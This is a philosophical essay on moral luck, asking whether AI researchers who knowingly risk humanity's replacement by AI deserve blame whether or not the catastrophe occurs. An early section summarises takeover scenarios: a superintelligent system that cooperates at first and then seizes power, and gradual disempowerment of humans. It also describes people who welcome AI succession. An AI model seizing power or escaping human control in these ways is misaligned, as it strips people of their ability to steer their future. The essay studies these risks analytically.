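# Moral luck and blame for risking humanity's replacement by AI

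## What is the question about blame and luck?

Moral luck is a problem in ethics about whether chance can affect how much blame or praise a person deserves. Thomas Nagel (1979) gave the problem its modern form in *Moral Luck*, a reply to a paper of the same name by his fellow philosopher Bernard Williams. Philosophers mostly discuss it using small cases, such as whether a driver hits a child in the road or a bullet hits its target. The problem arises on a much larger scale for researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them continue their work even though they think it has a real chance of ending humanity or leaving AI systems in charge of humanity's future. The question is whether they deserve blame for taking that risk even if the disaster never happens, and whether they would deserve more if it did.

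Two hypothetical researchers, Ruth and Owen, live in separate worlds that are identical until their project ends. They do the same work for the same reasons and read the same evidence. Each believes the project has a 10% chance of ending in humanity's replacement by AI, the kind of figure some insiders state publicly. Neither wants that result. AI replaces humanity in Ruth's world but not in Owen's, and Owen moves on to another job. The question is whether Ruth deserves more blame than Owen, and whether Owen deserves any.

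If the figure is right, Owen's case is the more common one. If ten worlds each had one such project, about nine of the projects would end as his did, so most people who take a gamble of this size will never have a catastrophe to be blamed for.

### What replacement covers

Replacement here means that AI systems take humanity's place because humans either die out or permanently lose control of their future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "replacement doctrine" in a milder sense, for the view that AI will take over some or most of the tasks that people now do. Only the first sense matters for Ruth and Owen.

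Permanent loss of control, unlike extinction, needs a test, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a strict one. The surviving humans must have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary handover meets this test. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly holds that humanity has control as long as it can collectively set and reset the goals that determine its future.

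AI could replace humanity suddenly or slowly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a range of scenarios. At one extreme, a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then seizes power. At the other, people gradually cede economic, political and social functions to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops the slow version, in which the AI systems need not coordinate to seize power. It argues that once AI displaces people, the mechanisms that kept institutions responsive to them begin to fail. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, depends less on its citizens. The slow version could also end in extinction, because the loss of human influence would be global and permanent and human flourishing takes a lot of resources.

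Slow replacement complicates blame because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows, each decision along the way could be reasonable on its own. The example avoids this problem by supposing that Ruth's project causes the replacement. Outside the example, it may be far harder to say what any one person caused.

Some people would welcome humanity's replacement by AI. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a gathering of "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold the machines back, even if humans go extinct. Staff from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attending does not show that they agreed. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a wider group who reject successionism but still want "posthumans"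 to supplant the biological species. These posthumans would be humans whose minds had merged with machines or moved on to computers, so it is unclear whether their arrival would count as replacement by AI.

Others are merely resigned. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man building AI at one of the big laboratories. The man expected AI to rule over people permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone might die.

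Ruth and Owen hope that AI does not replace humanity, so any charge against them concerns only the risk. A researcher who hoped for replacement would be aiming at it, and a critic could object to that intention too.

### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Blaming Ruth is different from judging that her world has gone far worse than Owen's, though the two are easily confused. The judgment about their worlds would be just as true if an asteroid had done the damage. As Nagel observes, people who blame someone for what he did are judging him, not just thinking it bad that it happened.

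Causing a harm is not enough for blame either. Nagel takes from Williams the case of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible about his part in the death, in a way that a bystander would not, but he has nothing to reproach himself for. Ruth is causally responsible for the replacement and Owen is not, but that alone does not settle what either of them deserves.

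Wrongness and blameworthiness are harder to separate. An act is wrong if the person ought not to have done it, and a person is blameworthy if she deserves blame for what she did. Someone with an excuse can act wrongly without being blameworthy. Miller (2019), in *Ignorance and Blame*, gives essentially the following case. A host sweetens a guest's tea, unaware that somebody has secretly swapped the sugar for arsenic. Poisoning the guest was wrong, but the host is not to blame, because nobody could reasonably expect him to know. In Miller's companion case, the host keeps arsenic and sugar on the same shelf in unlabelled jars. He is just as ignorant of what he is putting in the tea, but he is blameworthy because he could easily have labelled the jars.

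Not everyone accepts that the first poisoning was wrong. Miller concedes that one might reasonably think a blameless person did nothing wrong. He replies that on most moral theories an act is wrong if it actually has certain features, whatever the person could have known about them. On what he calls subjective theories, whether the act is wrong depends instead on the evidence available to the person. *Being Fully Excused* objects more thoroughly, arguing that ignorance, duress and compulsion, the standard examples of excuses, can all bear directly on whether the act was permissible.

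Even so, *Being Fully Excused* is a case for redrawing the line between justification and excuse, not for abandoning it. What a person ought to have done remains a different question from what response she deserves. *What is an excuse?* (2018) defends this separation by proposing that different criteria guide the two judgments.

Ruth and Owen cannot plead simple ignorance, as the host can, because each of them puts the chance of replacement at 10% and goes ahead. If they have a defence, it is more likely to be that the work was worth the risk, and so not wrong, than that they did not know about the risk.

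Whether someone has a bad character is a separate question from whether he acted wrongly. An envious man who hates other people's success may congratulate them warmly and do nothing to spoil it. Nagel notes that people still condemn him as envious, although he has done nothing wrong. Similarly, Owen's work could be permissible even if he is vain, or wrong even if he is kind and conscientious.

Computer scientists have also separated these notions in order to define them formally. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern, 2018) treats causality, blameworthiness and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. It defines a degree of blameworthiness relative to the agent's "epistemic state", meaning the probabilities she assigns to different accounts of how the world works and the values she places on outcomes. Ruth and Owen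 have the same probabilities and values, so this definition should give them the same degree of blameworthiness and treat the difference between them as one of causality. That result follows from how the definition is set up, and someone who thinks that actual outcomes matter to blame would reject the set-up.

Philosophers also disagree about what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame sorts the theories into cognitive, emotional, conative and functional ones. On a cognitive theory, blaming someone is fundamentally making a judgment about her. The question about Ruth and Owen can be asked on any of these theories because it concerns what each of them deserves, and Ruth may deserve blame even if nobody survives to blame her.

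### The Control Principle and four kinds of luck

The main reason for treating Ruth and Owen alike is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. Under this principle, people are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that if two people differ only in ways that neither of them could control, they deserve the same moral assessment.

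The idea that people shouldn't be blamed for what they can't control, or judged differently because of luck, has strong intuitive support. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, the urge to blame her fades. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of only one of them, few people would think worse of the driver who killed the dog. The idea goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who held that a good will keeps its full worth even when bad fortune stops it from achieving anything.

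The corollary seems to apply to Ruth and Owen. Each controlled whether to join the project and whether to stay, but not how the 10% chance turned out. If the corollary is true and nothing else distinguishes them, they deserve the same blame.

Everyday judgments of blame often depend on luck. Nagel describes a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the pavement. If the pavement is empty, the driver has committed a fairly minor offence, and other people reproach him mildly. If he hits and kills pedestrians, he is to blame for their deaths and will probably be charged with manslaughter. His recklessness is the same in both cases, and he had no control over whether pedestrians were there.

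According to Nagel, moral luck occurs when a significant aspect of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and people still judge him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the disputed condition that they judge him correctly. Hardly anybody denies that people judge the two drunk drivers differently, and the problem of moral luck is whether they are right to do so.

Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck. Resultant luck is luck in how a person's actions turn out. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person faces, as with a man who became a concentration camp officer but would have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person someone is, including their inclinations, capacities and temperament. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which Nagel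 connects with the problem of free will.

Resultant and circumstantial luck matter most for AI researchers. Ruth and Owen differ only in resultant luck. Circumstantial luck separates both of them from someone equally able and willing who would have joined the project but never received an offer.

Constitutive and causal luck apply much more widely. If they cancel blame for people who gamble with humanity, they also cancel it for careless poisoners and drunk drivers. Nagel thought that once the demand for control covers all four kinds of luck, the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point", and he did not claim to have a solution. Anyone who uses the Control Principle to argue that Ruth and Owen are equally blameworthy therefore has to explain why the same principle, applied to all four kinds of luck, would not excuse them both, along with everyone else.

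### Three questions to keep apart

The question of whether the outcome changes blame concerns the difference between Ruth and Owen. "More blame" can mean two things. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes the scope of a person's responsibility from its degree. A successful murderer's responsibility has a wider scope than a failed one's because it includes a death, but both may be blameworthy to the same degree. Ruth likewise has more to answer for than Owen, but it is disputed whether she is also more blameworthy.

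If Ruth is no more to blame than Owen, that does not determine how much blame each deserves. Both might deserve the heavy blame that people would want to lay on Ruth, or the light blame, perhaps none, that Owen would get in practice.

The level of blame depends on whether it is wrong to impose such a risk on everyone even when no harm follows. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the leading AI companies expose everyone to an unacceptable risk. If he is right, the charge applies in Owen's world as much as in Ruth's. A person can believe that bad outcomes increase blame and still hold that Owen did wrong, which is how most people view a drunk driver who hits nobody.

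The 10% in the example is a credence, meaning how probable each researcher thinks replacement is. Its evidential probability is how probable it is given the evidence they had, whatever they believed, and the evidence they both read might support a number other than 10%. If it supported one in a million, Owen took a tiny risk while believing it was enormous. If it supported 40%, he took a risk four times as large as he thought.

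Ruth and Owen share the same belief and the same evidence, so moving from one of these figures to the other changes the case against each of them by the same amount and cannot make one more blameworthy than the other. A judge looking back after the disaster in Ruth's world may feel that the danger must have been obvious, and a judge in Owen's world may feel that it was never real. Each would then be using the outcome to choose the probability, and would have let luck affect the verdict without deciding that it should.

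If Owen believed the risk was 10% when the evidence supported 40%, he was ignorant of part of the risk he was taking. Whether that ignorance excuses him depends on how he came to be wrong, as it did for the host with the unlabelled jars.

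## Does a catastrophe make the person who risked it more blameworthy?

Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. On most days nothing comes of it, and he has only a slight lapse to reproach himself for. Then one day a child runs into the road and dies because he cannot stop in time. Nagel points out that this man will blame himself for the death, whereas a faultless driver would only feel terrible. Yet he was just as negligent on the days when nothing happened, and he had no control over whether a child ran out.

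Nagel finds that in such cases a person's overall culpability seems to correspond roughly to how much he was at fault multiplied by how serious the outcome was. Ruth and Owen are equally at fault, but Ruth's outcome was far more serious, so by this formula she is far more culpable.

The pattern cannot be exactly right. If a harmless outcome counts as zero, multiplying fault by harm gives zero blame, but people do reproach a drunk driver who gets home safely. Replacement is about as serious as an outcome can be, so multiplying by it would make almost any fault enormous. A technician who allowed the disaster by skipping a routine check might count as more blameworthy than a murderer. Anyone who thinks that outcomes add to blame has to accept that result or explain where the effect levels off.

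Nagel also gives a reason to treat these reactions as real moral judgments rather than passing shock. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, as he races upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. Ruth and Owen could likewise state both verdicts the day before their project ends, without knowing which will apply. This shows that the judgments are stable, but they could still be mistaken, and Nagel does not claim to have vindicated them. He writes that, from the point of view that ties responsibility to control, holding people to account for what chance adds is akin to strict liability. The law sometimes holds people liable in this way, regardless of fault, but doing so "seems irrational as a moral position".

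### Answering for more without being worse

Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility is the simplest way to resist Nagel's pattern, because it means Ruth can be responsible for more than Owen without being more blameworthy. On this view, the man running upstairs is right that if the baby has drowned, he has done something awful. He would be wrong only if he inferred that this made him more blameworthy than an equally careless parent whose baby was fine.

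A critic can ask why having more to answer for should never make someone more blameworthy. A man who deliberately poisons two people is surely worse than a man who poisons one. Zimmerman's defender will reply that the second poisoning involved a second choice, or at least a worse intention, whereas Ruth made no choice that Owen did not make. This reply is fair but relies on the Control Principle. The distinction lets someone who already accepts the principle describe Ruth and Owen without contradiction, but it gives no independent reason to accept the principle.

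Zimmerman also applies the principle to more than outcomes. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George kills Henry because Henry insulted him. Georg would freely have killed Henrik in the same way, but he was deaf and did not hear Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is responsible to the same degree as George because of what he would have done, although the scope of Georg's responsibility is zero, since there is nothing he is responsible *for*. By this reasoning, anyone who would have done Ruth's work if offered the job is as blameworthy as Ruth.

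Many people will find that hard to believe. Some critics doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would freely have done. Others object that nobody can be responsible without being responsible for something. Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who grew up in an idyllic, isolated society and never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would have collaborated in a country like Nazi Germany, but Hanna does not think she is as culpable as someone who actually collaborated.

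Most philosophers who want to treat Ruth and Owen alike therefore try to rule out only luck in outcomes, and allow that luck in circumstances can affect blame. Robert Hartman rejects this division. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, he compares the two reckless drivers with two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, though only one gets the chance. He holds that the driver who kills and the judge who takes the bribe are more blameworthy than their counterparts. In *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, he argues that it is unstable to accept some kinds of moral luck while rejecting others as unfair.

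In one argument, Hartman compares three people with the same plan to commit murder. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman reasons that if circumstances can affect blame, Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. Off-Target resembles Bulls-Eye about as closely as Sneezy resembles Off-Target, so Off-Target should be less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

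The first step is the obvious one to resist, because Sneezy and Off-Target naturally seem equally blameworthy. It is more plausible that luck in circumstances matters in Nagel's example of the man who would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. But that man never faced the officer's choice, which is a much bigger difference than a sneeze. Owen faced every choice that Ruth faced and made each one as she did, so we can treat the two of them alike while judging differently someone who never received an offer.

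### Outcomes as evidence

People rarely know exactly what somebody else intended or how committed he was. A successful murder is some evidence that the murderer had a complete plan and meant to carry it out, and a failed attempt is weaker evidence. According to what philosophers call the epistemic argument, this is why people judge the successful murderer more harshly. He deserves blame for his state of mind, and they use the outcome as evidence of it. If they knew that a failed murderer had been just as determined, they would no longer be inclined to treat the two differently.

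In Ruth's case, the catastrophe could be evidence of carelessness rather than of determination to bring about replacement, since that was not her aim. Rosebury (1995) points out in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* that being committed to other people's welfare is not enough to meet one's moral obligations. A person also has to assess the circumstances and the probabilities, and allow for her own fallibility in doing so. An outsider who knew only that Ruth's project had ended in disaster might reasonably suspect that she had done this badly.

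The outsider would also learn something about the risk itself. Suppose he had thought the project was equally likely to carry a 1% risk or a 19% risk, an average of 10%. Disaster is nineteen times as likely at the higher figure, so after the disaster he should be 95% confident that the risk was 19%. That inference is sound, but it counts against Ruth only if the evidence she had at the time pointed to the higher figure.

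The example is a problem for the epistemic argument because it leaves nothing to infer from the outcome. Ruth and Owen have the same evidence, credence and motives, and they took the same care. Someone who accepts all this and still thinks Ruth is more blameworthy cannot be treating the outcome as evidence of a difference between them. A defender of the argument has to say that such a person has not fully taken in the description, perhaps because nobody in ordinary life learns this much about another person. Whether that explains people's judgments is an empirical question.

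### The coach's choice

Enoch (2019), in *Playing the Hand You're Dealt*, approaches the problem through decisions that have little to do with morality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes his example, a basketball game is tied with seconds to go, and the coach must choose who takes the last shot. If one player would score from there 60% of the time and another 40%, picking the better shooter is rational even if she misses, and picking the other on a whim is a poor choice even if the ball goes in. A sensible judge evaluates the choice by the odds available to the coach and ignores the result.

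At least one serious way of evaluating choices therefore does not depend on luck in the result. Enoch argues that a moral version of it is worth having, partly because people want to predict how others will behave. How well someone chooses is a better guide to her future conduct than how her choice turned out. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to give Owen another project. If the 10% figure was right, his good result gives the laboratory no reason to trust him more than it would have trusted Ruth.

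This appeal to prediction is the weaker part of the case. People use past results to predict behaviour, whether or not they should. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman has also offered an account of what blame is for that leads to a different conclusion about outcomes. Bernard Williams would not have accepted the starting point about rationality, because he thought only success could justify a gamble like that of the painter Gauguin, who abandoned his family for his art.

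A more serious doubt is whether the comparison with the coach holds. The only complaint anyone has against the coach for the missed shot is that she chose badly. But blame is often about what one person has done to another, and Nagel insists that how things turn out determines what a person has done. A defender of Enoch can answer that what Ruth did to everyone is part of the scope of her responsibility, but the quality of her choice determines the degree. The disagreement is then about whether blameworthiness is a judgment of a person's choice or of what she did. Enoch's example shows that it makes sense to judge the choice, but not that blame has to be a judgment of that kind.

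### Guilt, resentment and freak winds

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, starts from the feelings that the sceptics try to explain away. People resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and they feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves. When deciding what to do, they treat the consequences as relevant to how good or bad their choice would be. Moore argues that the best and simplest explanation of all this is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

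The strength of this argument depends on how weak the rival explanations are. If people resent Ruth more because they suspect she was more careless than Owen, their resentment is no evidence that the outcome itself matters. Moore's side must also explain exactly how results change what someone deserves, and the difficulties with Nagel's multiplication show that this is hard. It is also unclear whether the resentment people feel toward drunk drivers would extend to a person who ended humanity, since nobody has yet faced such a case.

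Moore also thinks the Control Principle seems so attractive because it resembles a better principle, that blame should not depend on luck in the everyday sense. Luck in that sense means freakish events, not everything outside our control. Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way from the same distance. One hits his target, but a sudden hurricane-force wind carries the other's bullet wide. It would be odd to call the first gunman lucky because no hurricane arrived. He had no control over the wind, but he controlled the killing in the normal sense of the word. Moore thinks blame may depend on ordinary results like this one.

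On this reading, Ruth cannot defend herself by calling the disaster a freak accident, because she thought it had a one-in-ten chance of happening. A researcher whose harmless-looking program ended the world through a billion-to-one chain of accidents could use that defense.

Sceptics can agree that freakish results should not count towards blame and still deny that uncontrolled results count. The woman who steps on your toes because somebody pushed her is an awkward case for Moore. A push on a crowded train is not freakish, yet it excuses her completely, so lack of control seems to be enough to excuse her.

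Michael Otsuka has proposed a principle that handles this case better: a person is blameworthy only if she had the kind of control that would have allowed her to be entirely blameless. The woman on the train lacked that control, but a drunk driver had it, since he could have left his car at the bar. When a person had such control, Otsuka allows the degree of blame to rise with the harm. He borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between brute luck, which befalls people, and option luck, which is the outcome of a gamble they could have anticipated and declined. Ruth's luck was option luck, because she knew the odds and could have worked on something else.

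Otsuka's proposal is probably the best defence of the view that Ruth is more blameworthy, because it answers the objection that blaming her more would be unfair. She had a sure way of avoiding all blame and did not take it, but the same is true of Owen. Their shared choice explains why Ruth cannot disown the catastrophe, and a sceptic will say that this again concerns the scope of her blame, not its degree. To show that she is also more blameworthy, Otsuka relies on the idea that degrees of blameworthiness match degrees of reasonable resentment. If one reckless driver kills a dog and another narrowly misses one, he thinks the first dog's owner can reasonably feel more resentment than the second's. The sceptic finds the extra resentment understandable but not justified.

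### Responsibilities that outrun control

Margaret Urban Walker thinks the debate assumes the wrong picture of a person. The Control Principle would suit "pure" agents, who are responsible only for what they control. Real people are caught up in events they do not fully control, and Walker argues that their "responsibilities outrun control". A good friend accepts that she will have to help with troubles she did not cause and could not foresee. Much of life depends on people who look after others and repair damage without first checking whose fault it was. Nobody could rely on pure agents to do this, so a world of pure agents would be worse to live in.

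People who reject resultant luck can reply that they keep nearly all of what Walker values. They can hold that everyone has a duty to minimise the risk of doing harm and to cultivate qualities that help them act well when things go wrong. They can also separate the duty to help from blame. A mother may have to pay for the window her son broke, though nobody thinks she is more blameworthy than a mother whose son's ball missed.

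Walker's argument applies especially poorly to replacement. Her examples involve work that remains after a misfortune, such as caring for the injured or restoring what others have lost. If Ruth's project has killed everyone, no such work remains, and if people have permanently lost control of their future, she cannot give it back. Ruth may have had serious responsibilities beyond what she controlled, but they would have applied before the disaster, when Owen had them too.

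### Letting the feelings differ

Those who hold that Ruth and Owen deserve equal blame need not expect them to feel the same. Williams's truck driver is blameless, but he feels what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander can share. Agent-regret is regret about one's own action, with the thought that things would have gone better had one acted otherwise, and it often brings a wish to make amends. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes it as a distressing feeling about the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. Other people will try to console the driver by telling him he was not at fault, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would think much less of him if he took that view at once and showed no regret.

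Agent-regret weakens Moore's inference from feelings to blame. If a driver who deserves no blame can rightly feel terrible about a death, then we can't conclude that Ruth deserves more blame than Owen just because she would feel far worse.

Rosebury suspects that the driver's special regret may really be a worry that he was at fault. A driver can almost never be sure that he did everything possible, so it is rational for him to wonder whether he could have gone a little more slowly, kept nearer the middle of the road, or noticed the child playing there earlier. This explanation is plausible for driving, but it seems less plausible as a complete account, since a driver who later saw proof that nothing could have saved the child would hardly stop minding that he was the one at the wheel. Ruth, by contrast, need not wonder whether she could have acted differently, because she knows that she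 could have left.

Susan Wolf extends the idea from innocent people to guilty ones. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, including consequences one is not strictly responsible for. She compares it to generosity, since it involves a willingness to give more than justice requires. If the drunk driver who killed a pedestrian told the family that he was no worse than a neighbour who had driven home equally drunk, he might be right, but it would be a failing to say so to them. Wolf can therefore expect much more of him than of the neighbour without holding that he deserves more blame.

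Moore replies that if greater self-blame is appropriate for someone who has done greater harm, there is no good reason to deny that she is more blameworthy. Wolf can answer that a person may take responsibility for a death, grieve over it and try to make amends without believing that she is a worse person than somebody luckier. Darren Domsky raises an objection that is harder to meet. People judge those who cause harm to be more blameworthy, and do not just wish that they would blame themselves more. Wolf's account of how Ruth ought to feel does not explain why onlookers would condemn her more than Owen, so it has to be combined with an explanation that does.

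### What people judge when they see both cases

Most of this debate assumes that people judge the lucky and the unlucky differently. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested that assumption with several groups of people recruited online in the United States. In one story, Anna fills a bath and leaves her two-year-old son standing beside it while she answers the phone. She believes he will wait for her. When she comes back five minutes later, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

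One group of 196 participants each read about either Anna or Beth, while another 95 read both stories and rated both women. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was, how permissible her action was and how much punishment she deserved. The effect sizes below are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

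| Judgment | Effect of the death when people saw one story | Effect when people saw both | Share of those who saw both and rated the mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blameworthiness | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people could compare the two mothers, most thought that the death made no difference to blame. Of another 89 participants, 87% agreed with the statement that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, and 60% agreed completely. The result also held for a story about a toymaker who uses paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and does not have it tested. Of the 320 people who read both a version in which three children died and one in which none did, 83% gave the same blameworthiness rating in both.

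Kneer and Machery then investigated why people who see only one story are harsher when it ends badly. They asked 566 participants to judge either Anna or Beth, then asked what she knew and how likely an accident had been. On average, participants rated the wrongness of leaving the boy at 6.00 when he drowned and 5.17 when he did not, an effect size of 0.52. They did not think that Anna had known or believed more about the danger than Beth, but they put the average probability of an accident at 59% in Anna's case and 47% in Beth's. They were also more inclined to agree that Anna *should* have believed an accident was likely, meaning that she had been negligent.

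This imputed negligence statistically explained part of the death's effect on judgments of wrongness. It explained more in a similar study of the toymaker with 254 participants. Once Kneer and Machery controlled for ratings of negligence and probability, the children's deaths had no significant remaining effect on judgments of wrongness or blame. The deaths still had a direct effect on punishment, where the overall effect was large (1.07). Kneer and Machery attribute the pattern for blame to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely than it seemed beforehand once it has happened. They conclude that hardly anyone holds the intuition that is supposed to make moral luck a puzzle.

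That claim is slightly too strong. In the two sets of paired stories, 13% and 17% of people did rate the agents' blameworthiness differently, and Kneer and Machery admit that they cannot tell whether these answers were sincere or statistical noise. The participants also estimated the probabilities after giving their moral verdicts, so some may have chosen estimates to fit those verdicts. Kneer and Machery also mention unpublished findings which suggest that people's answers depend more on the outcome when the question is about "blame" than when it is about being "blameworthy".

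Even so, the experiments support the epistemic argument and weaken Moore's. People do seem to infer negligence from the outcome, though not intention. If much of the extra blame for people who cause harm comes from overestimating the risk they took, it is poor evidence that the harm itself makes them more blameworthy. The finding about punishment does not rescue Moore's argument. As Kneer and Machery note, citing Enoch and Marmor's *The Case Against Moral Luck*, the punishment someone deserves may depend on considerations such as deterrence as well as on blame.

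Anna believed that her son would stay by the tub, and the toymaker believed that the paint was safe, but Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance of replacement and carries on. It is therefore harder to accuse her of failing to notice a danger. If people who knew her estimate still judged her more harshly than Owen, imputed negligence would be a less convincing explanation. Even if a large majority blamed Ruth and Owen equally, that would not prove that they deserve the same blame, but it would mean that blaming them equally does not go against common sense.

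### What follows for Owen

If outcomes make no difference to blameworthiness, Owen deserves exactly as much blame as Ruth. He cannot defend himself by pointing out that nothing happened.

The philosopher Henning Jensen has suggested a way to be lenient towards people in Owen's position while accepting that they are as culpable as those whose risks cause harm. He argues that everyone takes some risks, and that blaming every risk-taker as severely as those who cause harm would demand a standard of care nobody could live by. But people who have caused harm, he argues, need to make amends to restore their own integrity. This reasoning makes sense for unchecked brakes and moments of inattention, but it is much weaker for Owen, because nobody has to run a 10% risk of ending humanity to live an ordinary life.

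If outcomes matter, Owen deserves less blame than Ruth, perhaps much less, but he may still deserve some. Otsuka thinks that the assassin who misses is blameworthy, though less so than the one who kills. The outcome alone would make Owen blameless only if blame required harm, and a defender of resultant luck need not think it does.

Owen might still say that the work was worth the risk, but he and Ruth could both have said that before they knew how it would end. Nagel, who gives results more weight than most do, says that some acts are so risky that "no results can make them all right". If Owen's work was one of those acts, he is still to blame for risking the end of humanity, though his good luck spares him blame for causing it.

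## Can a good result justify the gamble afterwards?

When Nagel says there are some acts that no result can make all right, he implies that results can make other acts all right. Williams based his side of the debate on that possibility. The example of the drunk drivers concerns whether a bad result adds to blame, while Williams asks whether a good result can justify a choice that was open to serious objection when the person made it.

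### The painter who has to succeed

In his *Moral Luck*, Williams describes a painter he calls Gauguin, though he doesn't keep to the facts of the real Gauguin's life. This Gauguin cares about his family and knows they will suffer if he goes. He leaves them anyway to live in Tahiti, where he hopes to become a great painter, though he cannot foresee whether he will. Williams claims that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". Gauguin has a basis for thinking he was justified if he succeeds, but not if he fails as a painter.

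Williams first argues that no moral rule could have justified Gauguin's choice in advance. A rule that lets great artists neglect their families is no use to Gauguin, who does not yet know whether he is one. A rule for anyone convinced of his own greatness would also cover people who are deluded. Williams thinks requiring the conviction to be reasonable would be no better, since it is unclear what would make it reasonable, and he asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

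Williams then argues that someone who reasoned well and had bad luck can usually stand by his reasoning, because he will face similar decisions and would make them the same way. Enoch's basketball coach is in this position, since she will have other games. Gauguin's choice is not one of a series. If he becomes a great painter, painting will give his later life much of its meaning, and he will judge the decision from within that life. He may be sorry for what his family suffered, but his most basic regret cannot be that he went. If he fails, he has nothing to set against the harm. In this sense, Williams says, success can justify Gauguin's decision *for him*.

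Some failures count against Gauguin more than others. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, he will never know whether he had the talent. Williams calls this failure extrinsic because its cause lies outside the project. It leaves Gauguin without a justification, but it does not show that he was wrong to go. If he paints for years and turns out to be mediocre, the failure is intrinsic to the project and makes his decision to go unjustified.

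An intrinsic failure can be partly due to someone else. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son to live with her lover, Vronsky. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended through extrinsic bad luck. Instead, the relationship fails because too much depends on it. That failure refutes the hope that could have justified her, even though its causes lie in Vronsky as well as in Anna.

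The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a decision was justified depends on what the person had reason to believe at the time. For Gauguin, that includes the evidence of his talent, the likely fate of his family and his reasons for thinking Tahiti would help. If he had never painted and simply felt he had greatness in him, later success would not make the decision rational. Defending a decision afterwards by citing its results, as people often do, is different from having been justified in making it.

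Williams agrees that Gauguin should think as carefully as the situation allows. He denies that Gauguin will mainly care about this when he looks back. Williams may well be right about what will matter to Gauguin, but it takes a further argument to show that Gauguin was justified.

### Revolutions that have to be won

Nagel finds a similar dependence on results in politics. Someone who starts a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime knows that he will be responsible for much pointless suffering if he fails, and that the outcome will justify him if he wins. In 1825 the Decembrists persuaded the troops under their command to revolt against the Russian tsar. Nagel says they would be heroes if they had established a constitutional government. Because they failed, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their troops received.

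Results matter more in judging a revolution than in judging a negligent driver. The driver's fault is less serious if the road is empty, though he still deserves no credit, whereas the result of a revolution can determine whether the overall verdict on it is positive or negative. Even so, a good result may leave part of the verdict unchanged. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, signed the Munich agreement, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Nagel thinks that if Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, the agreement would not be remembered as a great moral disaster, but Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs.

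Nagel does not accept that Gauguin's case shows morality to be subject to luck. If success gave Gauguin a *moral* justification, it would have to be true before he left that he would be justified if he became a great painter and that his act would be unforgivable if he did not. Nagel thinks Williams has not explained why the painter's later feelings should count as moral. The same kind of conditional judgment is easier to accept about the revolutionary, perhaps because his success would benefit the people he endangers.

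### Cured diseases and abundance

An AI developer is more like the revolutionary than the painter in this respect. Suppose Owen's project produces AI systems that cure most diseases and make everyone rich, and he says this vindicates the risk. Unlike Gauguin's family, the people Owen endangered also benefit. Some real developers weigh the danger against the prospect of success. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He puts the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at perhaps 10 to 25%, which he says leaves a 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. He was giving odds in advance and did not claim that success would excuse the gamble.

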